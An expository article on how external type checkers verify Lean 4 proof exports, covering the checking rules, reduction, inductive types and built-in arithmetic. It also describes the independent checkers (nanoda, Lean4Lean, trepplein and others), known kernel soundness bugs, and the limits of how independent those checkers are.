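lean4export is short, and Berman noted in *How deterministic is lean4export?* (Hanson, 2026) that nearly all of it is in a single source file, so a suspicious user could read it. Hanson found that seemingly irrelevant changes to a source file could alter the order of the exported declarations, probably because of the hash tables the exporter uses. Two exports of the same theorem may therefore differ as text, so a tool that compares them has to parse both. Burnham once considered identifying entries by cryptographic hashes of their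 content instead of by number, which would have given every environment a unique fingerprint. Another participant objected that the soundness of a proof would then also depend on the hash function.

The exporter also has to load the .olean file, with the risks that involves. According to Reservoir, comparator's sandbox lets lean4export read the file system but write only to the directory for system devices. Someone who receives a proof from a stranger can avoid loading the .olean file by asking for the export file instead. The stranger then controls the exporter, but a correct checker will still reject an invalid proof. The recipient also has to compare the statement and its definitions with the intended ones.

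## How an external checker verifies an export file

An external checker first parses the export file into tables of names, levels and expressions, and a list of declarations. It starts with an empty environment, checks the declarations one at a time and adds each one that passes. A declaration can refer only to those already in the environment, so by the time the checker reaches a theorem, it has checked everything the theorem depends on.

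No single document contains all the rules. When Xue asked on Lean's forum for a description other than the C++ source code, Böving pointed to Carneiro's master's thesis on the logic of Lean 3 and to Ullrich's doctoral thesis, which covers the changes in Lean 4. Bailey also suggested his own book, *Type Checking in Lean 4*, which explains most of the steps in prose and pseudocode.

### The checks on each declaration

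The checker runs the procedure below on every declaration except inductive types and quotients. The function `infer` computes the type of an expression, and `defEq` tests whether two expressions are definitionally equal.

```
check(d):
  require: the environment has no declaration called d.name
  require: d.universeParams has no duplicates
  require: d uses no universe parameter outside d.universeParams
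  require: d.type and d.value have no free variables
  require: infer(d.type) is a Sort
  if d is a theorem:
    require: infer(d.type) is Prop
  if d has a value:
    require: defEq(infer(d.value), d.type)
  add d to the environment
```

Each declaration's name must be new because later declarations refer to earlier ones by name. If a file could declare `odd` twice, the second definition would change the meaning of every theorem already proved about the first.

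Universe parameters are variables that stand for levels, so one declaration can work at every level of the hierarchy. A declaration has to list the universe parameters it uses. A free variable is one that no binder introduces. In an export file, this would be an index that counts past the outermost binder. An expression that contains a free variable has no definite meaning.

The stated type must itself be a type. `Nat.succ`, for example, is a function, so nothing can have the type `Nat.succ`. For a theorem, the type must also be a proposition.

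The last requirement covers the proof. `infer` computes the statement that the value proves, and `defEq` compares it with the theorem's statement. As in a replay, the theorem is not in the environment yet, so it can't be used to prove itself. The checker accepts an axiom once its type passes.

The four quotient declarations have fixed types, which are hard-coded in the checker. The checker compares these with the types in the file. It also checks that the file defines equality properly, because quotients depend on it.

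### Inferring a type

`infer` has one rule for each kind of expression. These are the main ones:

```
infer(variable x)          the type recorded for x
infer(Sort u)              Sort (u + 1)
infer(constant c)          the type of c in the environment
infer(f a)                 reduce infer(f) to the form ∀ (x : A), B
                           require: defEq(infer(a), A)
                           result: B with a in place of x
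infer(fun (x : A) => b)    require: infer(A) is a Sort
                           result: ∀ (x : A), infer(b)
infer(∀ (x : A), B)        find u and v with A : Sort u and B : Sort v
                           result: Sort (imax u v)
```

The rule for an application `f a` covers the use of a general theorem in a particular case. Suppose `h` is a proof that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. The checker finds the type of `h 5` by substituting 5 for n, which gives 5 + 0 = 5. It rejects `h True` because `True` is not a natural number.

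The rule for functions works in the opposite direction. To prove a claim about every n, one takes an arbitrary n and proves the claim for it. An implication p → q is a "for all" type in which q does not depend on the proof of p, so a proof of p → q is a function from proofs of p to proofs of q.

The last rule uses `imax`, so the type `∀ (x y : Sort 3), Nat` belongs to `Sort 4`, while `∀ (x y : Sort 3), True` belongs to `Prop`.

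The checker also has to compare universe levels, which can be equal even when they are written differently, such as max(u, u + 1) and u + 1. It treats two levels as equal if each is at most the other. The value of imax(u, v) depends on whether v is 0, so the checker tests the inequality once with 0 in place of v and once with v + 1. *Type Checking in Lean 4* takes this method from trepplein, Gabriel Ebner's checker for Lean 3.

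The same De Bruijn index can refer to different variables in different places. When `infer` enters the body of a function, most checkers therefore replace the bound variable with a temporary free variable that has a unique identifier and stores its type. They turn it back into an index when `infer` leaves the body. The ban on free variables applies only to finished declarations.

The theorem `t` from the previous section, which states that p holds whenever there is a proof h of p, needs only these rules:

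```
stated type:  ∀ (p : Prop) (h : p), p
  Prop                         has type  Sort 1
  p                            has type  Prop, which is Sort 0
  ∀ (h : p), p                 has type  Sort (imax 0 0) = Prop
  the whole expression         has type  Sort (imax 1 0) = Prop

value:  fun (p : Prop) (h : p) => h
  h                            has type  p
  fun (h : p) => h             has type  ∀ (h : p), p
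  the whole expression         has type  ∀ (p : Prop) (h : p), p
```

The first half confirms that the stated type is a proposition. The second half infers a type for the value, and the inferred type is identical to the stated one, so the checker accepts `t`. If the function returned `p` instead of `h`, only one index in the file would change, but the inferred type would end in `Prop` instead of `p`, and the checker would reject the theorem.

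### Reduction

The inferred and stated types are often written differently. Lecture slides by Carneiro (2025) give a minimal example. If τ is a type, `(fun α => α) τ` and τ are different expressions, although the first one computes to the second. The checker handles such cases by reducing expressions, which means carrying out steps of computation on them. It uses these reductions:

| Reduction | Step | Example |
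|---|---|---|
| beta | apply a function to its argument | `(fun x => x + 1) 3` ⇝ `3 + 1` |
| delta | replace a name with its definition | `odd` ⇝ `fun n => ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1` |
| iota | apply a recursor to a constructor | `Nat.rec z s (succ n)` ⇝ `s n (Nat.rec z s n)` |
| zeta | substitute a local definition | `let x := 2; x + 1` ⇝ `2 + 1` |
| projection | take a field out of a structure | `(a, b).1` ⇝ `a` |
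| quotient | apply a lifted function to an element's class | `Quot.lift f h (Quot.mk r a)` ⇝ `f a` |

In the iota example, z is the result for zero and s computes the result for a successor. The example leaves out the argument that gives the type of the result.

The checker usually reduces an expression only to weak head normal form, where the outermost part can't be reduced any further, and leaves the parts inside alone. For example, it reduces `(fun x y => y + x) 0` to `fun y => y + 0` and stops, because the remaining function has no argument yet. It evaluates arguments only when it needs them. For instance, before it can apply a recursor, it has to reduce the value that the recursor takes apart until a constructor appears.

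### Comparing two expressions

Some expressions count as equal even though neither reduces to the other, so the checker needs further rules:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| eta for functions | `fun x => f x` equals `f` |
| eta for structures | `(q.1, q.2)` equals `q`, for any pair q |
| eta for unit types | `u` equals `v`, if their type has one constructor and no fields |
| proof irrelevance | `h₁` equals `h₂`, if both prove 2 + 2 = 4 |
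| rule K | `Eq.rec m h` ⇝ `m`, for any `h : a = a` |

Rule K lets the checker reduce a recursor applied to a proof that isn't a constructor application. For example, if a theorem assumes a proof h of a = a, h is a variable, so iota reduction alone can't proceed. By proof irrelevance, h equals `Eq.refl a`, so the checker can substitute `Eq.refl a` and continue. The rule applies only to inductive propositions that are not mutual or nested and have exactly one constructor, which takes no arguments apart from the type's parameters. If the constructor took other arguments, the checker would have to find values for them.

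These rules have to be tried in some order. The one below roughly follows the description of the official algorithm by Carneiro:

```
defEq(s, t):
  if s and t are the same object, or known to be equal: return true
  if both are functions, "for all" types, sorts or literals:
    return whether their parts are equal
  reduce s and t without unfolding definitions
  if s and t prove equal propositions: return true
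  while s or t starts with a definition:
    if both start with the same one and have equal arguments:
      return true
    unfold the definition with the greater height and reduce again
  if s and t start with equal terms and have equal arguments:
    return true
  return whether an eta rule makes them equal
```

Most of this order is for speed. The checker tries proof irrelevance before unfolding because proofs can be very long, and it needs to compare only the propositions they prove. If both sides apply the same definition, the checker compares the arguments first, since f(a) equals f(b) whenever a equals b. If they differ, the two sides may still be equal, because f may ignore its argument, so the checker must then unfold f.

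A definition's height is one more than the greatest height among the definitions it uses. When the checker compares a definition of height 12 with one of height 10, it unfolds the first, because the first may use the second. The reducibility hints in the export file supply these heights. *Type Checking in Lean 4* also recommends that checkers cache failed comparisons of arguments, because repeating them takes too much computation.

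### Inductive types

For an inductive type, the checker has to decide whether adding the type and its recursor would make the logic inconsistent, since there is no value to compare with a stated type. It checks that each constructor's arguments have proper types and that its result belongs to the type being defined, and then applies two stricter tests to the constructor.

The first is strict positivity. Lean's *Inductive Types*, a chapter of the reference manual, gives an example of a type that fails it:

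```
inductive Bad where
  | bad : (Bad → Bad) → Bad
```

A value of type `Bad` would contain a function that accepts any value of `Bad`, including the one that contains the function. This circularity is enough to prove `False`. The checker therefore rejects any constructor argument in which the new type appears to the left of an arrow. It also rejects an argument of type `f Bad` where `f` is an unknown function, because `f` might put `Bad` to the left of an arrow. This test also rejects some harmless types.

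The second test checks universe levels. If a constructor stores an arbitrary type from `Type`, the new type must belong to `Type 1` or higher. Without this rule, someone could define a type that stores any type from its own universe, which would bring back the contradiction that levels prevent. Propositions are exempt, so their constructors may store something from any level.

Lean restricts what a function can produce from a proof. Suppose p and q are both true. Then "p or q" has one proof that uses p and another that uses q, and proof irrelevance makes the two equal. If a function could return 0 for the first proof and 1 for the second, 0 would equal 1. The recursor for "or" can therefore produce only proofs, not data such as numbers.

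The recursor may produce data if the proposition can have at most one proof anyway. Lean tests this by checking that the proposition has at most one constructor and that each of the constructor's arguments is a proof or already appears in the proposition. `False`, "and" and equality pass. "There exists" fails because its constructor stores a witness. For example, no Lean function can extract the number 1 used in the proof of `three_is_odd`, although other proofs can use the fact that such a number exists.

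### Generating the recursor

Once the type has passed, the checker builds its recursor from the constructors. The recursor for the natural numbers has this type:

```
Nat.rec : (motive : Nat → Sort u)
        → motive zero
        → (∀ n, motive n → motive (succ n))
        → ∀ n, motive n
```

The motive describes what the recursor produces for each number. If `motive n` is a proposition, the recursor is ordinary induction. The second line is the base case, the third is the induction step, and the last is the conclusion for every n. If `motive n` is a data type, the same recursor defines a function by recursion. Recursors for other types follow the same pattern, with one case for each constructor and an induction hypothesis for each constructor argument of the same type.

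The checker also generates a computation rule for each constructor, which iota reduction uses. It compares its own recursor and rules with those in the file. A recursor with too strong a type or a wrong computation rule may be enough to prove `False`.

Mutual types refer to one another, so the checker handles them as a group. Carneiro gives the example of defining "even" and "odd" together, with n + 1 even if n is odd and odd if n is even. Each type has its own recursor, but both recursors contain motives and cases for the whole group. A proof by induction about even numbers can then include steps for the odd numbers in between.

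A nested type takes more work. A tree might consist of a node with a list of smaller trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

`Tree` occurs here inside the parameter of `List`, which is a separate type with its own recursor. The kernel temporarily replaces `List Tree` with a copy of `List` that holds only trees, and this turns the declaration into a mutual one:

```
mutual
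  inductive Tree where
    | node : TreeList → Tree
  inductive TreeList where
    | nil  : TreeList
    | cons : (first : Tree) → (rest : TreeList) → TreeList
end
```

It runs the usual checks on this pair, generates the recursors, and then replaces `TreeList` with `List Tree` throughout. `TreeList` never enters the environment. The kernel does this translation itself. Breitner (2024) reports in *nested inductives in the kernel* that he had assumed the elaborator did it, until he saw that the recursor for `Tree` mentions `List Tree` directly and has one motive for trees and another for lists of trees.

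If the outer type is built from other types, the kernel has to copy those too. An array in Lean contains a list, so for a type that contains arrays of itself, the kernel has to copy both the array type and the list type.

Lean 3 did this translation outside the kernel. Lean 4 moved it into the kernel for performance, so a complete external checker now has to reproduce it. The translation is easy to get wrong, and two checkers have made the same mistake in handling a type parameter that no constructor uses.

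### Checking 2 + 2 = 4, and built-in arithmetic

This theorem requires a computation:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := Eq.refl 4
```

`Eq.refl` proves that anything equals itself, so the inferred type of the value is 4 = 4. The checker compares this with 2 + 2 = 4. Both are equations between natural numbers with 4 on the right, so the checker only has to compare 4 with 2 + 2. The plus sign can stand for many kinds of addition, and several delta and projection steps reduce it to `Nat.add`, the addition of natural numbers.

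In Lean's logic, 2 is the successor of the successor of zero, and the definition of `Nat.add` uses recursion on the second number. Adding zero changes nothing, and n + succ m is succ (n + m). The comparison then goes like this:

```
2 + 2  ⇝  succ (2 + 1)      and  4 = succ 3,  so compare 2 + 1 with 3
2 + 1  ⇝  succ (2 + 0)      and  3 = succ 2,  so compare 2 + 0 with 2
2 + 0  ⇝  2                 and  2 = 2,       so return true
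```

The method works for any two numbers, but the number of steps grows with the second one. A number with 20 digits would need more successors than any computer can store. Lean 4's kernel therefore has number literals, which it stores in the compact form that ordinary programs use. When `Nat.add` is applied to two literals, the kernel adds them directly, so 2 + 2 becomes 4 in one step. Carneiro counts 15 such built-in functions, including subtraction, multiplication, division and operations on binary digits. The kernel evaluates their arguments first, although it normally delays evaluating arguments for as long as it can.

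Using a library for arithmetic with large numbers means trusting more code, because the library is typically much longer than the rule it replaces. Checkers written in different programming languages tend to use different libraries, so running several checkers offers some protection against a bug in any one library.

The built-in operation must also agree with the definition in the file. Suppose a file defined `Nat.add` as multiplication. The checker would get 5 for `Nat.add 2 3` with its built-in addition and 6 by unfolding the definition, and so could prove 5 = 6. According to Carneiro, the official kernel does not check that the two agree. He calls this technically unsound, but notes that an attacker would have to replace Lean's prelude, the module that defines the natural numbers, and that Lean does not support replacing it.

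That defence is weaker for an external checker. The prelude is part of the export file, so whoever supplies the proof can also supply the definition of addition. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists this as an open problem. The quotient types are short enough to write into a checker by hand, but the full definitions of the number operations are too complex. Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker, instead tests the equations these operations should satisfy. For `Nat.add`, it confirms that a + 0 equals a and that a + succ n equals succ (a + n). By induction, any definition that satisfies both equations gives the right sum for every pair of literals.

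String literals raise similar questions, because a string in Lean's logic is built from a list of characters, while a checker stores it as ordinary text. Bailey (2024) explained in *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)* that both kinds of literal are optional in nanoda. The user switches them on in a configuration file.

### Why a checker can reject a valid proof

The rules of Lean's logic determine which expressions are definitionally equal, but no program can decide this correctly in every case. Carneiro's thesis on Lean 3 proves this using the fact that no program can tell, for every Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), whether it ever halts.

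The argument uses accessibility, which Lean needs for recursive functions that don't just follow an inductive type's constructors. A number is accessible under a relation if everything below it is accessible, and a function may recurse from a number to anything below it. If the relation is "greater than" instead of "less than", n + 1 counts as below n. Zero is not accessible under this relation, because the chain 0, 1, 2 and so on never ends. But a theorem may assume that it is, and the checker has to handle false assumptions like any others.

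Under this assumption, one can define a function that checks whether a Turing machine has halted after n steps. If it has, the function returns 0; otherwise, it calls itself on n + 1. The function's value at 0 is definitionally equal to 0 exactly when the machine halts. A checker that always decided definitional equality correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

Real checkers avoid this problem by failing to recognize some true equalities. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/alg-conv-trans-acc"* contains a small example. A function `f` recurses on a proof `a` that the number 1 is accessible. Because `a` is only a variable, `f 1 a` can't be reduced. By proof irrelevance, `a` equals a longer proof that starts with a constructor, and with that proof in place of `a`, `f` can take a step. `f 1 a` therefore equals the result of that step, but to verify this directly, the checker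 would have to construct the longer proof. Rule K does not help, because the constructor for accessibility takes an extra argument. The checker also can't expand such proofs whenever it gets stuck, because here each step makes the term larger and the process never ends.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* shows that nanoda accepts each of the two steps as a separate theorem but rejects the theorem that combines them. Of the 36 programs in the Arena's table, 34 reject the combined theorem, including the official kernel, while one runs out of time and one declines the file. The Arena counts both accepting and rejecting the combined theorem as correct.

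Lean's *The Type System* states that definitional equality is not transitive, which is true of the relation the kernel computes. The statement may look like a mistake because Carneiro's formal rules make definitional equality transitive. The kernel's tests, however, can succeed for a and b and for b and c but fail for a and c. A user who runs into this failure can write out the intermediate step, and the checker then accepts the proof.

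A second problem is that reduction may never end. Carneiro adapts a construction by Abel and Coquand in which a proof reduces forever, and shows that it can keep the equality test from finishing even when the test only checks whether some number equals 1. Checkers therefore need limits. Lean4Lean stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls to its main functions, a limit high enough to check all of Mathlib.

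Time is a more common obstacle than either of these, since an unlucky choice of what to unfold can make checking very slow. People who write Lean proofs notice only whether the official kernel is fast enough, so their proofs may come to depend on the order in which it performs its steps. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that a checker with a simpler strategy will probably be too slow on such proofs, and it recommends studying an existing kernel before writing a new one. Carneiro aims only to handle the proofs people actually write, and does not try to stay fast on files designed to be slow.

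An external checker can reject a valid export because it doesn't match the official kernel. Lean changed how its kernel treats strings in 2025. In Xue's thread, the main version of nanoda rejected a valid export of Lean's own library because it did not yet have this change, while a newer development version accepted it. The official kernel can also run compiled code during a reduction. Carneiro chose not to support this in Lean4Lean because the compiled code may behave differently from the definition it stands for.

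All these failures are safe because the checker rejects a valid proof rather than accepting an invalid one, but they make rejections harder to interpret. The Arena reports every failure of nanoda as a rejection, whether nanoda found an error in the proof or stopped for some other reason. If the official kernel accepts a theorem and an external checker does not, the cause may be a soundness bug in the kernel or a missing feature or limit in the checker, and someone has to inspect the declaration to find out which.

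## The independent checkers: trepplein, nanoda and Lean4Lean

When two kernels agree on a proof, their agreement is stronger evidence if different people wrote them and neither copied much from the other. Three checkers make up most of the history of external checking in Lean. Gabriel Ebner's trepplein checked Lean 3 proofs and is no longer developed. Chris Bailey's nanoda also began with Lean 3 and now reads Lean 4 exports. Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a translation of the official kernel into Lean, and he is trying to prove it correct.

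### The Lean 3 checkers

Ebner wrote trepplein in Scala. The *trepplein* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to March 2017. The checker read export files in Lean's old text format. Its README points to two other checkers, tc and leanchecker. Daniel Selsam wrote tc in Haskell in 2017. The leanchecker it mentions is a bare-bones version of Lean's own kernel, unrelated to the program of the same name that replays .olean files today.

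Carneiro recalls that Lean's developers had followed the news of soundness bugs in Rocq (formerly Coq), an older proof assistant with a more complicated kernel. They advertised Lean's simpler foundations and its several external checkers as reasons it would avoid such bugs.

The last recorded change to trepplein is from March 2022. Siddhartha Gadgil started a Lean 4 port in September 2023, but the last change Ecosyste.ms records for it is from 2 January 2024, and it still has Ebner's README. The 2026 version of Carneiro's paper still describes a Scala checker as forthcoming. None of the 36 programs in the Lean Kernel Arena's table of late November 2026 is written in Scala. The main part of trepplein that survives is its method for comparing universe levels, which Bailey's book describes.

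### Why Lean 4 started without one

Lean 4 had no exporter until 2023, so the old checkers could not check its proofs. Even with an exporter, they would have failed, because they supported none of the kernel's new features. Carneiro regards most of these features as mere abbreviations, but says that nested inductive types and the eta rule for structures change the theory significantly.

Lean itself had no second implementation to build on either. The elaborator has its own type checker, but it doesn't do everything the kernel does, as Carneiro pointed out when announcing Lean4Lean in October 2023. The biggest gaps are in checking that inductive types are valid and in handling nested types. As far as he knew, Lean4Lean was the first complete Lean 4 kernel besides the official one. Nanoda followed three months later.

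### Nanoda

Bailey wrote the first nanoda, in Rust, to learn how Lean works internally. He announced it as Chris B in the forum thread *Another Lean type checker* (2019), where he said he hoped to explain all of the code in annotations. The checker could already check the mathlib of the time, which took 44.3 million calls to the type inference function and 4.7 million to the definitional equality function.

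Carneiro asked whether nanoda could also record how it established each equality. Lean proof terms omit these computations, so every checker has to redo them and needs the whole reduction algorithm to do so. With a record, a much simpler program could verify the proof without implementing any type theory. Bailey's attempts at logging had produced runaway files of 300 MB, and Carneiro feared the output could reach 5 terabytes, though he thought numbered references to repeated terms would help. Bailey offered to try, but the thread ends without a result.

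With support from the Lean FRO, Bailey brought nanoda up to date for Lean 4 in January 2024 and published the first draft of *Type Checking in Lean 4* at the same time. The program has no command-line options apart from the path to a configuration file, which a project can keep under version control next to its proofs. For the theorem `three_is_odd` from the first section, the file could look like this:

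```
{
  "export_file_path": "three_is_odd.ndjson",
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Classical.choice", "Quot.sound"],
  "unpermitted_axiom_hard_error": false,
  "nat_extension": true,
  "string_extension": true,
  "num_threads": 4,
  "pp_declars": ["odd", "three_is_odd"],
  "pp_to_stdout": true,
  "print_success_message": true
}
```

The permitted axioms here are Lean's three standard ones. By default, nanoda stops with an error if the file contains any other axiom, whether or not a theorem uses it. That is too strict for most exports of a whole library, because Lean's core library declares `sorryAx` and the axioms for trusting compiled code even when nothing in the file depends on them. If the user sets `unpermitted_axiom_hard_error` to `false`, nanoda leaves the unlisted axioms out of its environment and fails only when a declaration refers to one. A proof that contains `sorry` fails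 under either setting. Bailey's example permits a fourth axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, because most exports mention it.

This test is more reliable than `#print axioms`, which has to trace a theorem's dependencies and can miss some, as the Ethereum project found. Nanoda doesn't trace dependencies. Any reference to an axiom it has left out is a reference to an unknown name.

The two `extension` settings for number and string literals are off by default, although Bailey expects most users to want them. Someone whose proof doesn't need literals can leave the settings off and trust less code. `pp_declars` lists the declarations that nanoda should print back.

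`num_threads` sets how many declarations nanoda checks at once. This is safe in principle because a later theorem depends only on an earlier theorem's statement, so nanoda can check the proofs in any order as long as all of them pass. The Lean Kernel Arena runs nanoda with four threads. It also raises each thread's stack size from 16 to 256 MiB, because some tests recurse more deeply than nanoda's fixed limit allows.

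Getting people to run nanoda took longer than updating it. The day after Bailey's announcement, Morrison asked what it would take to include nanoda in Mathlib's automatic tests. It needed Rust's build tools and a modified copy of lean4export. Within days, Bailey published ready-made binaries, which removed the need for the build tools, but the modified lean4export was still required. In June 2025 he reported a separate workflow that runs nanoda on every new version Mathlib tags. Speed is not an obstacle, because nanoda now uses about half as much processor time as the official kernel to check Mathlib.

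### Lean4Lean

Carneiro announced Lean4Lean as a direct port of the official kernel's C++ code. Lean4Lean's main function takes an environment and a declaration and returns either a larger environment or an error. The official kernel has a function with the same interface, so one can replace the other. Carneiro chose Lean partly so that users could look inside a kernel and see how it reduces a term, and partly because Lean, unlike Rust or Scala, is designed for proving things about programs as well as writing them.

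Mario Carneiro announced Lean4Lean on 13 October 2023, before he had dared to run it. Six days later it could check all of Lean's own package in 21 seconds, compared with 15 for the official kernel. On Mathlib, which the official kernel checked in 21 minutes, Morrison stopped one Lean4Lean run after eight hours and another after nine. One cause was a bug in how Lean4Lean cached results, and another was a handful of proofs that took unusually long to check. One lemma in algebraic topology, for example, took the official kernel 9.4 seconds and Lean4Lean at least five minutes.

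By the end of the month, Carneiro had a complete run, in which the slowest declaration took 35 seconds, about twice as long as in the official kernel. The slow declarations came mostly from areas such as category theory, where even stating a goal can require a difficult definitional equality. Few were long tactic proofs, which are slow to elaborate but quick for the kernel to check. The episode helps explain why a port keeps every optimization of the original. Carneiro thought it hard to tell which ones matter, since an optimization may make a difference only for a few unusual proofs.

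The paper's timings compare Lean4Lean with lean4checker, which does the same job using the official kernel:

| Library | Official kernel | Lean4Lean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 37.01 s | 44.61 s | 1.21 |
| Batteries, an extended standard library | 32.49 s | 45.74 s | 1.40 |
| Mathlib, with Batteries and Lean | 44.54 min | 58.79 min | 1.32 |

Both programs ran in a single thread on a 12th-generation Intel i7 processor. The paper's abstract gives the slowdown as 20 to 50 percent, slightly wider than the range in the table. Carneiro attributes the slowdown mainly to Lean's compiler and to how Lean represents data, and doesn't expect it to shrink until the compiler improves. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* now lists a 20 percent slowdown for Mathlib on the Arena's machines.

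Lean4Lean's command-line program reads .olean files, not export files, so it needs the same caution with a stranger's proof as leanchecker does. Like leanchecker, it can check modules separately or, with `--fresh`, check everything from an empty environment. With `--compare`, it also runs any declaration that takes longer than a second through the C++ kernel, to find out whether Lean4Lean is unusually slow on it. The checker is also sensitive to the version of Lean used to build it, because it tests that the prelude's basic definitions are the ones it expects. Carneiro released the version now in Lean's package index on 10 October 2026.

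### What Carneiro has proved about it

Carneiro aims to prove two theorems. The first is that everything the kernel accepts follows from the rules of Lean's type theory, stated abstractly and independently of any program. The second is that this type theory has a model in set theory, which implies that it has no proof of `False`. In 2023 he worried more about the first, because a large program leaves a lot of room for trivial errors.

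Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out an unconditional proof in Lean that Lean is sound, so the model requires set theory with added axioms about very large sets. Carneiro doesn't have to prove that reduction always ends, because Lean4Lean limits its nested calls.

The abstract theory has only six kinds of expression, compared with twelve in the kernel. It replaces a local definition with its value, for example, and treats the numeral 5 as five applications of the successor function to zero. A translation connects the kernel's expressions with those of the theory, and the proofs about the program then take this form:

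```
inferType(e) returns A         →  e has type A in the theory
whnf(e) returns e'             →  e and e' are definitionally equal
isDefEq(s, t) returns true     →  s and t are definitionally equal
```

The last two lines assume that the expressions are well typed. Carneiro has proved these statements, and a similar one for the version of `whnf` that doesn't unfold definitions. The statements cover only what the kernel accepts. If `isDefEq` returns `false`, the two expressions may still be definitionally equal, since the algorithm has to miss some true equalities.

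The proof has large gaps. It doesn't cover inductive types, access to a structure's fields, or the function that adds a declaration to the environment. Carneiro considers the last gap the most significant, because nobody can use a kernel without that function. He has verified a type checker for expressions in a fixed environment, but not yet a program that works through a file from the first declaration to the last. The omission of inductive types also matters, because the official kernel's soundness bug of July 2026 was in its handling of nested inductive types.

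The verified part also depends on some conjectures. The best known is unique typing:

```
if e has type A and e has type B, then A and B are definitionally equal
```

If the checker has shown that a equals b as elements of one type, and that b equals c as elements of another, it can conclude that a equals c only if the two types are the same. Unique typing guarantees that they are.

Carneiro's 2019 thesis presented unique typing as a theorem, but he has since found an error in the proof. The proof sorted typing derivations into numbered levels to allow induction. When a term at level j replaces a variable in a derivation at level i, the induction requires the result to stay at the higher of the two levels. Carneiro can only show that it is at level i + j, so the induction fails. He still believes unique typing holds. Soundness doesn't depend on it, because there are other ways to reach the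 set-theoretic model, but the proof that the checker is correct needs it in some form. The project's README, *Lean-for-Lean* on Reservoir, still lists it as a conjecture.

The theorem about the model is further from being proved. According to the abstract of the January 2026 POPL talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, nobody has formalized Lean's soundness proof. The abstract theory in the paper also doesn't yet define what a valid inductive type may add to the environment.

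MetaRocq, a similar project for Rocq, put the proofs first. Its developers have proved more than Carneiro has, including that their checker accepts everything it should, but it can't yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks some of Rocq's features. Carneiro first built a checker with all of Lean's features and left many of the proofs for later, which is more useful to someone who wants to re-check a Mathlib proof today.

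### The bug that a failed proof exposed

The verification has already exposed one soundness bug. Every Lean expression carries a 64-bit field with facts that the kernel often needs. Twenty of the bits record how far the expression's variables reach beyond its own binders, and zero means there are no such variables. If the field shows that a function's body doesn't use its argument, the kernel can save work by returning the body without substituting anything.

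To prove that this shortcut is correct, Carneiro had to prove that the stored number is always right. But a number that needs more than 20 bits doesn't fit. The code checked for overflow with a Lean function that prints an error message and then continues with a default value. The default was zero, so the kernel acted as if there were no variables and allowed every shortcut.

Universe levels have a similar field with the same weakness. If a variable was nested deeply enough inside a level, the kernel failed to detect it and could treat two different levels as equal. That makes `Prop` equal to `Type`, which leads to a contradiction. Nobody would write such a level by accident, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find the bug. Carneiro found it after failing to prove a theorem and working out why.

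Lean's developers fixed the bug by moving the error into C++, where it stops the program. This prevents the false proof, but the definition in Lean's logic still describes a number that always fits into 20 bits. The proof about the kernel assumes that this number is correct for every expression, however large, which contradicts the definition. No expression that Lean can build exposes the contradiction, but for now the proof depends on an assumption that is, strictly speaking, unsound.

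Running Lean4Lean as a second checker would probably not have caught this bug. Lean4Lean and the C++ kernel both use Lean's expression type, so both relied on the same field.

### How independent they are

In his slides, de Moura lists nanoda, Lean4Lean and nanobruijn, another checker in Rust, under the heading of independent kernels, and argues that disagreements between such kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Lean4Lean's README is more cautious. It warns that the program probably shares bugs with the C++ kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". The origins of the main checkers support the README:

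| Checker | Language | Where the code comes from | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| tc | Haskell | Daniel Selsam, for Lean 3 | Lean 3 only |
| trepplein | Scala | Gabriel Ebner, for Lean 3 | inactive |
| nanoda | Rust | Chris Bailey, for Lean 3 and then Lean 4 | in use |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | port of the C++ kernel by Mario Carneiro | in use |
| nanobruijn | Rust | fork of nanoda | experimental |
| kiota | Rust | written from scratch | in the Arena |

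The July 2026 bug shows how much the origin of the code can matter. The official kernel lacked a check on nested inductive types. According to Lean's release notes, nanoda did not have this bug. Lean4Lean did, as *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports, because Carneiro had ported the code for inductive types along with everything else. Rewriting a program in another language protects against memory errors and mistakes in a number library, but a missing check is missing in the translation too. (Nanoda, in an older version, had an unrelated bug of its own.)

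The same closeness helps the verification. Carneiro reports that most of the bugs and oddities he found in Lean4Lean are also in the official C++ kernel, so a proof about one is strong evidence about the other. If Lean4Lean differed more from the official kernel, it would be a better second check, but proofs about it would be weaker evidence about that kernel.

A fork can also differ from its original in its algorithm. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes a fork of nanoda that keeps De Bruijn indices instead of substituting temporary free variables. It stores an offset with each pointer, so that shifting all the indices in an expression takes one addition. It also organizes its caches differently. A bug in nanoda's substitution or caching might therefore not carry over to nanobruijn, but a bug in code the fork left unchanged would. In late November 2026, the two checkers had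 identical results on the Arena's 30 corner cases, which are files with no agreed right answer.

A checker written from scratch may still use much the same algorithm as the official kernel. The developer of kiota started from scratch, and according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, the program works out the recursors' computation rules and K flags instead of trusting the export file. But the need to check Mathlib in a reasonable time still pushes any author towards the official kernel's order of unfolding. In the Lean Kernel Arena's table, kiota, nanoda and Lean4Lean each differ from the official kernel on five of the 30 corner cases. By that rough measure, Lean4Lean, though a port of the official kernel, is no closer to it than the other two, which suggests that agreement on corner cases is a poor guide to which bugs two checkers share.

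People can also pass on a misunderstanding without copying any code. Bailey wrote both nanoda and the book from which other developers learn to write checkers, so a mistake in his reading of the rules could end up in their checkers too. AI models may cause the same problem on a larger scale. Claude wrote all of nanobruijn's changes to nanoda, and if the same model writes several checkers, they may all contain the same mistake even if they have different owners and share no code.

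Finally, all these programs are meant to implement the same logic. If its rules allowed a proof of `False`, every faithful checker would accept that proof. Finding such an error requires studying the rules. Carneiro's thesis studied them for Lean 3. The theoretical half of Lean4Lean is meant to do the same for Lean 4, and inductive types are the largest part still missing.

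## Testing the checkers, and the bugs found in them

Running a checker on Mathlib without errors shows that it can handle real proofs, but not that it would reject a false one, because Mathlib contains no false proofs. A program that accepted every file would also pass this test. To find out whether a check is missing, someone has to write a file that only that check would reject.

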